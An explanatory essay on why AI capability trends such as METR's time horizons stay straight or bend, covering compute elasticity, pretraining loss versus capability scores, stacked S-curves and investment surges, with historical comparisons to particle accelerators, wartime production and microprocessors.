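Training after the text-prediction phase also changes how much capability each doubling of effective compute adds, though the change does not appear on every measure. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress accelerated on three of them around when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to WeirdML's conditions, which recent training has not focused on: models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

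Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it misses this kind of progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. More recently, loss has fallen faster without a matching change in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* that the ECI did not break its trend at the same time. If both are right, a given fall in loss now corresponds to about a seventh as many ECI points as before. METR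 researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which a test of text prediction would not detect.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated elasticity. METR (2026) accepts that its new suite slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, and considers the improvement worth it. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's measured horizon and raised GPT-5's, which increased the ratio between them by a factor of at least 2.4. If effective compute grew 13.7-fold a year between those models, the change of tasks alone raised the apparent elasticity by at least 0.14, almost a third of Whitfill and colleagues' value.

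A small number of tasks can have a similar effect. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two more successes lengthened a horizon considerably. It adds that a developer could achieve this by collecting training problems in machine learning and cybersecurity, which the suite covers. The extra training would take little compute but would lengthen the horizon sharply. Dividing the growth in horizon by the growth in compute would then give a very high elasticity that would not carry over to other work.

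### What a drifting factor would do

Suppose effective compute keeps growing 13.7-fold a year while the elasticity falls by 10% a year. The doubling time rises from seven months to almost twelve after five years, and the trend line on a logarithmic chart bends gently downward. To keep the doubling time at seven months, developers would by then have to increase effective compute 84-fold a year. The bend in Whitfill and colleagues' data suggests this kind of decline, although the decline in their data depends on the amount of compute rather than the date.

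If the elasticity instead rises by 10% a year, the doubling time shortens to about 4.3 months over the same five years, even if inputs grow no faster. METR's trend since 2023 is already at that pace. Repeating the Llama and Qwen test on a family of reasoning models in several sizes would help show whether the elasticity has risen or inputs have grown faster. A slope well above 0.454 would mean that each doubling of compute now adds more capability than it did before.

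## Why the total can stay straight while each method levels off

Most methods of improving a technology eventually stop producing gains. Progress is slow while people learn to use the method, then fast, then slow again as the method nears its limits. On a chart, this path is an *S-curve*. Capability can still grow at a steady pace if developers keep finding new methods and progress from each one speeds up at about the time progress from the previous one slows down.

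### A model with four methods

Suppose that each new method eventually makes the time horizon ten times as long, and that the gains multiply. If the horizon $Y$ starts at one minute, then after $t$ years

$$\log_{10} Y = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \sigma\!\left(\frac{t - m_k}{0.5}\right), \qquad m_k = 1,\ 3,\ 5,\ 7.$$

Here $m_k$ is the year in which method $k$ improves fastest, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. The 0.5 means that each method takes about 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of its full gain, measured on a log scale.

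| Year | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 | Horizon (minutes) | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6× | 1.3× | 1.0× | 1.0× | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.9× | 7.6× | 1.3× | 1.0× | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 10× | 9.9× | 7.6× | 1.3× | 990 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 10× | 10× | 9.9× | 7.6× | 7,600 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10× | 10× | 10× | 9.9× | 9,900 | 100,000 |

From year 2 to year 6, the horizon doubles every 7.2 months on average, although no single method grows exponentially for long. Between the dates in the table, the horizon deviates from the straight line by about 5% at most. The doubling time at any moment varies between 6.3 and 8.4 months, a variation too small to detect in data as noisy as METR's.

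The trend bends because there is no fifth method, but the bend is hard to see at first. The horizon is 4% below the straight line in year 7 and 24% below it in year 8, both well within the error on METR's estimate for a single model. By year 9 it is less than a third of the line's value.

If a new method arrives every $\tau$ months and multiplies the horizon by $G$, the average doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\tau}{\log_2 G}.$$

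A constant doubling time therefore needs regular arrivals and similar multiplicative gains. If the gap between methods grows from two years to three, the doubling time rises from 7.2 months to 10.8. If the gap stays at two years but successive methods multiply the horizon by 10, then 5, then 2.5, the doubling time lengthens from 7.2 months to 10.3 and then 18. The gains needn't be identical, since alternating gains of 5-fold and 20-fold produce the same average doubling time as 10-fold gains. But if each method added a fixed number of minutes, the horizon would grow linearly.

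The methods also have to overlap. If each one rose and leveled off twice as fast while new methods still arrived two years apart, the total would rise in steps instead of a straight line. The doubling time would still average 7.2 months, but at any given moment it could be anywhere from less than four months to more than two years.

### Particle accelerators

The classic example is physicist M. Stanley Livingston's chart of particle accelerators' beam energies by the year each machine started up. beamjockey (2009), in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, quotes his observation that the upper edge of the points was "remarkably close to a straight line" on a logarithmic scale. Energy rose tenfold every six years, doubling about every 22 months.

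No single type of accelerator stayed on that line. Tigner (1981), in *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, describes how the energy of each type rose quickly, then levelled off as builders exhausted the technology, and a new type took over. Sessler (1988), in *New Particle Accleration Techniques*, also stresses that only the upper edge of these curves is exponential. The changes of technology didn't produce large jumps, though. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* models particle energy as a single exponential and finds no machine more than ten years ahead of the trend.

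Accelerator types levelled off largely because of cost. Panofsky (1983), in *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?*, explains that when a beam hits a stationary target, the energy available in the collision grows only with the square root of the beam energy. Doubling the collision energy therefore takes four times the beam energy and roughly four times the money. When two proton beams collide head-on, all their energy is available, so cost rises only in proportion to collision energy. Switching to colliding beams thus changed how much collision energy each extra dollar bought.

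The record machines still became more expensive. According to Tigner, energies rose about ten-million-fold in 50 years while the cost per unit of energy fell about a million-fold, so the leading machine cost roughly ten times as much as at the start. He warned that accelerators would take up a growing share of the field's money. Panofsky considered a proposal to build a machine in the desert for \$750 million that would reach particle energies of 20 TeV (trillion electronvolts). The proposal assumed a cost per unit of energy ten to twenty times lower than builders had achieved. He wrote that the drive to higher energies would have to end without new technology.

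The United States began building a machine of this kind, the Superconducting Super Collider, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after its estimated cost passed \$10 billion. Europe's Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008 in an existing tunnel, has a design energy of 14 TeV, compared with just under 2 TeV for the Tevatron near Chicago in the 1980s. Livingston charts convert a collider's energy into the beam energy that would have the same effect on a stationary target, which rises with the square of the collider's energy. By that measure, energy rose roughly 50-fold in a little over 20 years, while Livingston's trend would have produced a several thousand-fold gain.

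### Computer chips and disk drives

Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers made processors faster mainly by shrinking transistors. Smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so a chip could switch them faster without overheating. Once voltages couldn't drop much further, the clock speeds of ordinary processors levelled off at around 3 to 4 billion cycles a second. Chipmakers then put several processors on each chip, and later sold more specialised chips that do thousands of simple operations at once. For AI, they added support for less precise number formats.

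Computing power kept growing, but it became less useful for some purposes. A thousand processors are little help with a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Neural networks happen to run very well on many processors at once. A trend can therefore stay straight on the measure that suits the new method and bend on others.

Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who studied disk drives, was wary of how managers read S-curves. His 1992 paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II*, distinguishes better components, such as a more sensitive recording head, from new architectures, which rearrange the parts into a different product, such as a smaller drive. New companies had an advantage over established ones in architectures but not in components. He thought the usual picture of one S-curve crossing another was misleading for architectures, because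 their success depended on finding new customers as well as on technical progress.

His companion article on components is more relevant to AI. He found that component technologies levelled off at different points in different companies, and some companies got far more out of an old technology than rivals that had already abandoned it. Progress can stall because managers who expect a technology to mature move their engineers elsewhere, so a flat curve may reflect a company's decision rather than a physical limit.

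### Why new methods arrive on time

*Input substitution* could explain why a new method turns up whenever an old one fades, which would otherwise be an odd coincidence. Developers shift effort and money from an input whose returns are falling to one whose returns are still high. While the old method still brings large gains, they have little reason to spend much on an unproven one.

Take an invented case in which the horizon is proportional to

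$$P^{0.45} R^{0.15},$$

where $P$ is compute for pretraining, the initial text-prediction phase, and $R$ is compute for reinforcement learning. A developer has 100 units of compute and has put 99 into pretraining. Moving just one more unit into reinforcement learning lengthens the horizon by about 10%, even though reinforcement learning has the much smaller exponent. The best division is 75 to 25, which makes the horizon 43% longer than it was at the start. After that the developer gains nothing by moving compute around, and further growth needs a larger budget or another method.

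Substitution also requires another method to switch to. Tigner notes that physicists understood the potential of colliding beams long before they had the technology to build a collider. A stock of such ideas lets a field respond quickly when the leading method slows. Maintaining that stock takes money, and Tigner thought accelerator physics was spending too little on it. Only 1 to 1.5% of the field's operating resources went to truly long-range accelerator research, and he suggested about 4%.

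AI companies would probably substitute one input for another under regulation too. OpenAI and Anthropic have been debating whether developers should agree to limit pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects such a limit to push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning.

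### From pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In AI, the usual sequence is larger pretraining runs, then reinforcement learning, then more compute at run time. Each method builds on the earlier ones, unlike new accelerators, which replaced old ones. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and the resulting model can then spend longer on each task, so the gains multiply roughly as they do in the four-method model.

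The best evidence that one of these methods slowed while capability kept rising comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. To calculate the loss, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

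GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability they gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came out almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon doubled five times, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

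Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149, with all three losses between 0.902 and 0.904. Losses that close suggest that the three models share a base model, or nearly do, so the comparison comes close to holding pretraining fixed. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that models that don't reason improve by 6 points a year, and at that rate the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three and a half years.

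OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with a larger pretraining run over the same period. Its loss was clearly lower, at about 0.876. Pretraining still helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o but twelve below o3.

The comparison doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and run-time compute, because o1 and o3 used more of both. Pretraining loss can't be used to separate them either because, as Pachocki notes, writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower it. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

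Open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, suggest a more even split. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted each model's ECI score to its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov, who wrote the paper, is unsure whether the same is true of the leading closed models.

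### A limit or a pause

OpenAI's flat record may have flaws. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could hide a real improvement. OpenAI also admits the test sample is small, and Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov got much the same results with code, web pages and other text, so that bias is probably small.

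Even if the record is accurate, it doesn't show that pretraining had reached a limit. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI simply failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Google seems to have done better. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's researchers credited Gemini 3 Pro partly to improvements in pretraining, which surprised people who thought companies had largely exhausted that stage. Raschka thinks pretraining never plateaued and reinforcement learning just got most of the attention.

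This is the situation Christensen warned about, in which a method levels off at one company but not at others. OpenAI's loss also began to fall steeply in early 2026, so a finished S-curve drawn through the data up to 2025 would have been wrong. Input substitution is still a reasonable explanation of the flat period, since OpenAI was getting large gains from reinforcement learning at the time. But it's hard to tell how much the company shifted its effort by choice and how much it had to because its larger runs gave disappointing results.

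The frontier also combines the curves of different companies. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, roughly doubling their pace on the ECI. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and took the lead, and Anthropic caught up when it did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. If so, the frontier's second acceleration came from an existing method spreading to another company and isn't evidence of a new method.

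### Objections and replies

A sum of S-curves can fit almost any rising line after the fact, because each extra curve adds three adjustable numbers for its height, midpoint and width. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fits such curves to counts of AI papers and dates AI's third wave to between 2009 and 2040. A good fit is weak evidence that the waves are real. An exponential trend also doesn't need several technologies. Panofsky noted that the energy of electron-positron colliders had grown exponentially with only one.

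The best way to test the stacked-curve explanation is to measure the methods separately, as OpenAI's losses and Ivanov's regression do. At OpenAI, at least, pretraining loss did not fall in step with every rise in capability. If it had, the explanation would have looked unnecessary. But three methods over a few years are too few to establish that new methods arrive regularly.

Fitting a single S-curve is risky too. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that base models plateaued and that rapid improvements in reasoning kept overall capability growing for a while. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons and puts the point of fastest growth at 6 June 2025, which makes a plateau soon at least plausible. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of just under two hours, so a curve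 passing near it would level off at about four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was 12 hours, about three times that ceiling.

Surviving technologies are also over-represented in these histories. People write about accelerators and chips because the trends lasted for decades, and long cost records mostly exist for products that stayed on sale. Airliners got much faster between the 1930s and the first jets, but apart from Concorde they have hardly sped up since. Supersonic flight was the obvious next step, but it cost too much for most passengers. METR's trend is less open to this objection than most, because METR published it in March 2025 and it has held up as a forecast, though only for a short time, with later models matching or beating it.

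The most serious objection is that nothing guarantees a new method when the old one levels off. Panofsky's story about the physicist Luis Alvarez is a partial reply. Near the end of the Second World War, Alvarez argued that all proton accelerators would eventually be linear, because the cost of a cyclotron rose with the cube of its energy, while the cost of a linear accelerator rose only in proportion to its energy. He was right about the machines of the day, but designers of circular machines invented ways around the problem. Forecasts of a limit often fail because forecasters assume that nobody will invent anything. Panofsky hoped that new inventions would rescue his own field too, but none arrived in time at a price that governments would pay.

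AI companies have far more money than physicists had, and a strong incentive to look for the next method before the current ones level off. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had found one. In the four-method model, a fifth method would have lengthened the horizon by only 4% by year 7, just before the line would start to bend without it. The earliest signs would be in small experiments that the companies seldom publish.

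## How a burst of investment steepens a trend, with historical cases

A capability trend can steepen without any new method if developers start raising their budgets faster. An *investment surge* is a limited period in which spending grows faster than its long-run rate. According to the growth identity, a surge steepens the trend only while it lasts, and then the trend returns to its old slope from a higher level.

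### The arithmetic of a surge

In the worked example, spending grew 2.5-fold a year. If it instead grew fivefold a year for two years, while price-performance, run length and algorithms improved at their usual rates, compute would double one additional time in each of those years.

| | Before | During the surge | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth per year | 2.5× | 5× | 2.5× |
| Training compute growth per year | 4× | 8× | 4× |
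| Effective compute growth per year | 12× | 24× | 12× |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 7.4 months | 5.8 months | 7.4 months |
| Horizon compared with the old trend | 1× | rising to 1.9× | 1.9× |

After two years the developer has four times the compute it would otherwise have had. With an elasticity of 0.454, that makes the horizon about 1.9 times as long ($4^{0.454}$). From then on, the new line runs parallel to the old one on a logarithmic chart.

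More generally, suppose a surge adds $\Delta n$ doublings of compute a year for $D$ years. The lasting gain is

$$\text{horizon multiplied by } 2^{\,\varepsilon\,\Delta n\,D}, \qquad \text{time gained} = \frac{12\,\Delta n\,D}{n_C + n_A} \text{ months}.$$

Here the time gained is $12 \times 2 / 3.58$, or 6.7 months of ordinary progress. The elasticity cancels out because a higher elasticity increases the gain from the surge and the rate of ordinary progress by the same proportion. The estimate therefore holds even if the elasticity isn't 0.454, as long as it is constant.

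A seven-month lead is a modest return on the extra spending. A developer that started with a budget of \$100 million would be spending \$2.5 billion after two years instead of \$625 million. To stay seven months ahead, it would have to keep spending four times as much as on the old path from then on. If it froze its budget at the peak, spending on the old path would reach the same level in about 18 months. The horizon would double only every 11.7 months during that time and end up back on the old trend line, so the surge would have brought some progress forward without adding any.

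A surge of this size would also be hard to detect from the time horizons alone. Doubling times of 5.8 months and 7.4 months both fall inside the confidence interval for METR's original estimate, which used six years of data.

The result could change a good deal if either of two assumptions is wrong. One is that the extra money doesn't raise the price of chips. If the surge left prices twice as high as they would have been, the developer would get only twice the compute. The horizon would be 1.37 times as long, and the time gained would halve to 3.4 months.

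The other assumption is that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever happens to spending. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which would presumably surge as well. If experimental compute grows as fast as training compute, efficiency gains would speed up from threefold to about 5.2-fold a year, and the doubling time would fall towards 4.9 months. Compute drives all growth in this version, and the two extra doublings equal its normal growth in a year. The lasting gain would therefore be a full year of ordinary progress, or a horizon 3.1 times as long.

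Some of that gain would come late because efficiency takes months to respond to a change in experimental compute, so the trend would steepen and flatten gradually. Whitfill and colleagues also leave out, for simplicity, the time between getting chips and releasing a model trained on them.

### Why a war is a useful test

Past surges could show whether extra money really has this effect, but progress also attracts money. Lafond and colleagues, in their study of US production in the Second World War, explain the problem with a model by William Nordhaus. Let $c$ be the cost of making one unit and $Z$ the cumulative production, which they call experience. Each period, cost changes by

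$$\Delta \ln c = -a - b\,\Delta \ln Z.$$

Here $a$ is the progress that would happen anyway, for example through ideas from other industries, and $b$ is the effect of experience. Like the growth identity, the equation adds an outside trend to an elasticity times the growth of an input. A surge in production raises $\Delta \ln Z$, so costs fall faster until the surge ends.

Now suppose that demand grows at a rate $d$ for outside reasons, and that sales rise by $\eta$ per cent whenever the price falls by 1%. If everything grows exponentially, a researcher who compares cost with experience alone will measure a learning effect of

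$$\frac{a + b\,d}{d + \eta\,a}.$$

If experience has no effect on a product's cost, $b$ is zero. But if $a$ and $d$ are both 5% a year and $\eta$ is 1.5, the formula still gives 0.4. The data would seem to show that each doubling of experience cuts costs by 24%, even though the only causal effect was that lower prices increased sales.

The war largely removed this problem, because the military bought what it needed at almost any price. In 1940, officials placing contracts had twelve criteria, including price. By March 1942 they had only three, starting with speed of delivery, and had dropped price. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not simply rise in step with the date. The correlation between experience and date ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 across the data, compared with more than 0.9 in an earlier study of the chemical industry. This lower correlation made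 it possible to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately.

### American war production, 1940 to 1945

US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. From 1943 to the end of the war, the government spent four times as much on war production as it had in 1942.

Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of cost data. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft, five cover ships, and 23, mostly for motor vehicles, come from Ford's archives. The broadest gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 products and comes partly from a formerly classified handbook that one of the researchers found in the US National Archives. The third tracks army contract prices.

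A factory that has already made a million units learns little from the next thousand, and some products had long histories before the war. The researchers estimated this prewar experience for the two datasets on costs and prices. For example, US companies had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and built about 300,000 during it, so the researchers set each aircraft model's prewar experience at 20% of its wartime output. They then related monthly changes in cost to changes in experience, with a constant for outside progress. The handbook has only two dates per product, so for that dataset they compared the total changes.

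| Data | Fall in cost per month | Growth of experience per month | Effect of doubling experience | Share credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 20.1% | −14% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | −4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | −7% | 46% |

Overall, experience and outside progress contributed about equally. If the researchers had ignored outside progress, they would have overstated the effect of experience by about 17% for labour hours and almost 80% for the other two measures.

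The labour data show that the surge steepened the trend. At the measured rates, the hours needed per unit halved about every 10.5 months. If experience had grown half as fast, they would have halved every 16 months, and with no growth in experience, every 32 months.

It is less certain which gains lasted, because the data end in 1945 and include no peacetime trend before or after the war. For some products, though, the data cover a fall in output during the war. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling as cumulative production rose, as they should if gains from experience are permanent. A study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found the opposite, with productivity no longer improving once production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues report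 that this doesn't hold across their data.

The main rival explanation for the fall in labour hours is new machinery. Companies built and equipped factories on a huge scale, and a later study of Liberty cargo ships found that extra capital explained most of the gain in labour productivity that earlier researchers had attributed to learning. The new machinery and the large number of aircraft in the data may both help explain why labour hours fell so much faster than total costs. Whether the gains came from machinery or learning matters less for judging the effect of a surge than for a theory of learning, because the same war budgets paid for the machinery.

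The split between experience and outside progress is also fairly rough. Other plausible assumptions about prewar experience raise the share from outside progress, though not above about 70%. When the researchers let each army service have its own trend in contract prices, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate. Products differed greatly, so an average over hundreds of them is a poor guide to how a surge would affect any one technology. Most factories were also mass-producing fixed designs, while AI developers keep changing theirs.

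### Aircraft plants at full stretch

Even in wartime, the government had some reason to send orders to the factories that were improving fastest. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of this in aircraft production. Plants that later received large orders were often already improving, so traditional estimates of learning partly reflect how well officials picked suppliers.

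To separate demand from a plant's own efficiency, Ilzetzki predicted demand for each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. Battlefield conditions determined whether the military wanted more bombers or more fighters, so when it needed bombers, a bomber plant got more orders whether or not it had been improving. His data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models.

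For each extra 1% of demand, an average plant's productivity rose by about a third of a per cent. Productivity here means aircraft produced from a given amount of labour and capital, adjusted for how intensively the plant used its equipment, so running machines for longer would not by itself have produced this gain.

In the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60 to 100% more at wartime plants already near capacity than at those with slack. The fuller plants passed work to subcontractors, improved conditions to reduce absenteeism, and seem to have been quicker to replace custom building with production lines. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". This finding supports the version of the surge calculation in which methods improve faster as spending grows, though the plants were partly adopting methods that other industries already used.

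In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 aircraft for the whole war. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that this was beyond the country's capacity, but the aircraft industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

Government purchases rose from 9% of US output at the start of the war to 44% in 1945, then fell to 16% by 1948. Some of the efficiency gains may have lasted after wartime orders fell. Plants with high wartime output patented more over the following decade, but only if they had been running near capacity. Patents are weak evidence that production itself stayed more efficient. These results also overlap with those of Lafond and colleagues, most of whose labour series come from aircraft plants too.

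### Microprocessors in the 1990s

Computer chips are a less straightforward case. They improved unusually fast during the 1990s, when the internet boom increased demand for computers, and more slowly afterward. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai studied 453 Intel processors released between 1971 and 2008 and measured their performance by how fast they ran standard software.

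A chipmaker can raise performance by making transistors smaller, which makes them switch faster, or by using more of them. Adding transistors without shrinking them makes the chip larger, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. The most profitable policy is therefore to keep the chip's area constant and let the number of transistors, $N$, rise as their width, $\ell$, shrinks. If performance is $m$,

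$$m \propto \frac{N^{\alpha}}{\ell} \quad\text{and}\quad N \propto \frac{1}{\ell^{2}} \quad\text{together give}\quad m \propto \ell^{-(1+2\alpha)}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ measures how well the chip's design turns extra transistors into speed. Performance grows at $1 + 2\alpha$ times the rate at which transistors shrink, and this factor corresponds to the elasticity in the growth identity.

| Intel processors | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 | 2001–2008 |
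|---|---|---|---|
| Performance growth per year | 28.4% | 50.2% | 22.9% |
| Doubling time | 33 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| Years between manufacturing generations | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Conversion factor, $1 + 2\alpha$ | 2.06 | 2.56 | 1.28 |

The speed-up came mostly from new manufacturing generations arriving twice as often, and much less from better chip design. Equipment from companies such as Nikon, Canon and ASML made the faster pace possible. The slowdown happened because the conversion factor halved when heat forced Intel to switch to chips with several processors. New generations still arrived every two years.

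If the cause had been a surge followed by an ordinary slowdown, equipment would have improved more slowly after 2000 and the conversion factor would not have changed. Anyone who saw only the performance trend could easily have blamed the end of the internet boom, because the timing fits.

Pillai rejects the internet boom as the cause of the acceleration. In his model, higher demand could make Intel adopt new equipment more often but in smaller steps, and the average growth rate would stay the same. But Intel's transistors shrank by a similar factor with each generation. The argument is only partly convincing because the model takes equipment makers' pace of invention as given, so it cannot rule out that strong demand for chips led those companies to invest more in research.

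The spending record also gives little support to the case for a surge. According to IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* (2019), the industry's capital spending fell by a double-digit percentage in 1997–1998, in the middle of the fast period. Semiconductor Digest reported that South Korean chipmakers cut theirs by 32% in 1997.

Chipmakers did not obviously spend an unusual share of their income, either. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) puts the traditional rate of capital investment for companies that design and make their own chips at about 23% of sales, enough to support growth of 17% a year. In 2006 the share for the whole industry was 22.1%, according to Evertiq's *Memory suppliers fail history lesson—again!* (2007). Semiconductor Digest found that research spending averaged 14.6% of sales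 from 1978 to 2019 and was below that average in 2000. Budgets grew largely because sales grew. Most capital spending also goes to more factories, which increase output but don't necessarily make better chips. Equipment makers' research budgets would be a more relevant measure.

### How much of the fall in chip prices could last

Chip prices accelerated even more than performance. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, worked out how much of that better technology could explain. The cost of one component, such as a transistor, is

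$$\text{cost per component} = \frac{\text{processing cost per area} \times \text{area of the chip}}{\text{components per chip}}.$$

Each generation of memory chip had four times as many components as the last and about 1.4 times the area, while the processing cost per unit of area stayed roughly constant. The cost per component therefore fell to about 35% of its previous level. A generation usually lasted three years, so the cost fell 30% a year. When generations shortened to two years, it fell 41% a year.

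The 30% matches the long-run record from 1974 to 1995. But in the late 1990s, prices fell much faster than 41% a year. From late 1995, memory prices dropped by 64% a year until late 1998, and Intel's processor prices dropped by 62% a year until late 1999. Under the old trend, the number of components a dollar could buy doubled every 23 months. Faster generations could shorten this to 16 months, but the observed prices implied a doubling time of less than nine months.

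Flamm attributed the difference to temporary causes such as swings in demand and stronger competition, and expected price declines to settle at a little over 40% a year. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) found that Intel's profit margins on processors had shrunk substantially. A company can lower prices by accepting less profit, but not indefinitely, and doing so doesn't improve its chips.

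Prices are just as unreliable for measuring what happened afterwards. The World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015) reports that the official US index showed chip prices barely falling in the years after the mid-2000s, although the technology was still advancing rapidly. Three economists who investigated this mismatch focused on how the index was built.

The shift from three-year to two-year chip generations is the part of this history where money is most likely to have played a role. American chipmakers had been losing ground to Japan, and in the late 1980s the US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of \$200 million a year. From 1992 the industry also published a roadmap, a shared timetable of the technologies each new generation would need. This helped equipment makers have all the pieces ready at the same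 time. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three-year generations, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap planned for another two-year gap.

Flamm does not give SEMATECH all the credit. Korean and Taiwanese companies were becoming serious competitors, which gave American chipmakers another reason to move faster. He also thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating research from the effect of announcing a faster schedule. Once suppliers believed everyone else would be ready in two years, they had to be ready too.

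If SEMATECH did cause the change, temporary public money helped to produce a lasting change in the slope, which the surge calculation doesn't allow for. Government funding ended in 1996, but Pillai's data show new generations still arriving about every two years until 2008. The lasting change would then be due more to better coordination across the industry than to the amount of money.

An earlier and more tentative example is Japan, where the government and chipmakers jointly funded research programmes in the late 1970s, known as the VLSI Projects, to develop very-large-scale integrated circuits. Memory prices fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, and then by only 20% a year until 1994. Flamm suggests that the programmes may have reduced the cost of processing silicon, which would explain why prices fell faster than his formula predicts. The timing is consistent with a burst of investment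 speeding up progress, but new Japanese competitors were also entering the market, and the following decade brought trade disputes and then a surge in demand for personal computers. Any of these could have changed prices without changing the pace of the technology.

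## Bursts of investment within AI since 2012

If extra investment steepens an AI trend as the surge calculation describes, some input should speed up first, and the trend should return to its old slope when that input slows. We can check this against several unusually fast periods since 2012. Training compute grew very fast until about 2018, capability sped up in 2024, Anthropic's capability scores began to rise faster in late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026.

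### From two graphics cards to AlphaGo Zero

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Over the period they studied, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, compute rose more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, would have given about a sevenfold rise.

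Most of this growth came from spending. AlexNet's developers trained it for about six days on two consumer graphics cards that cost roughly \$1,000 together. Amodei and Hernandez thought that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. If it cost \$5 million, spending had risen 5,000-fold. AlphaGo Zero's longest run took 40 days, nearly seven times as long as AlexNet's, so better chips and better use of them account for the remaining factor of about nine. Spending therefore accounts for about two thirds of the doublings. This split is rough because AlphaGo Zero ran on Google's own chips, which have no market price. The growth also depended on researchers first learning how to spread one training run over many chips.

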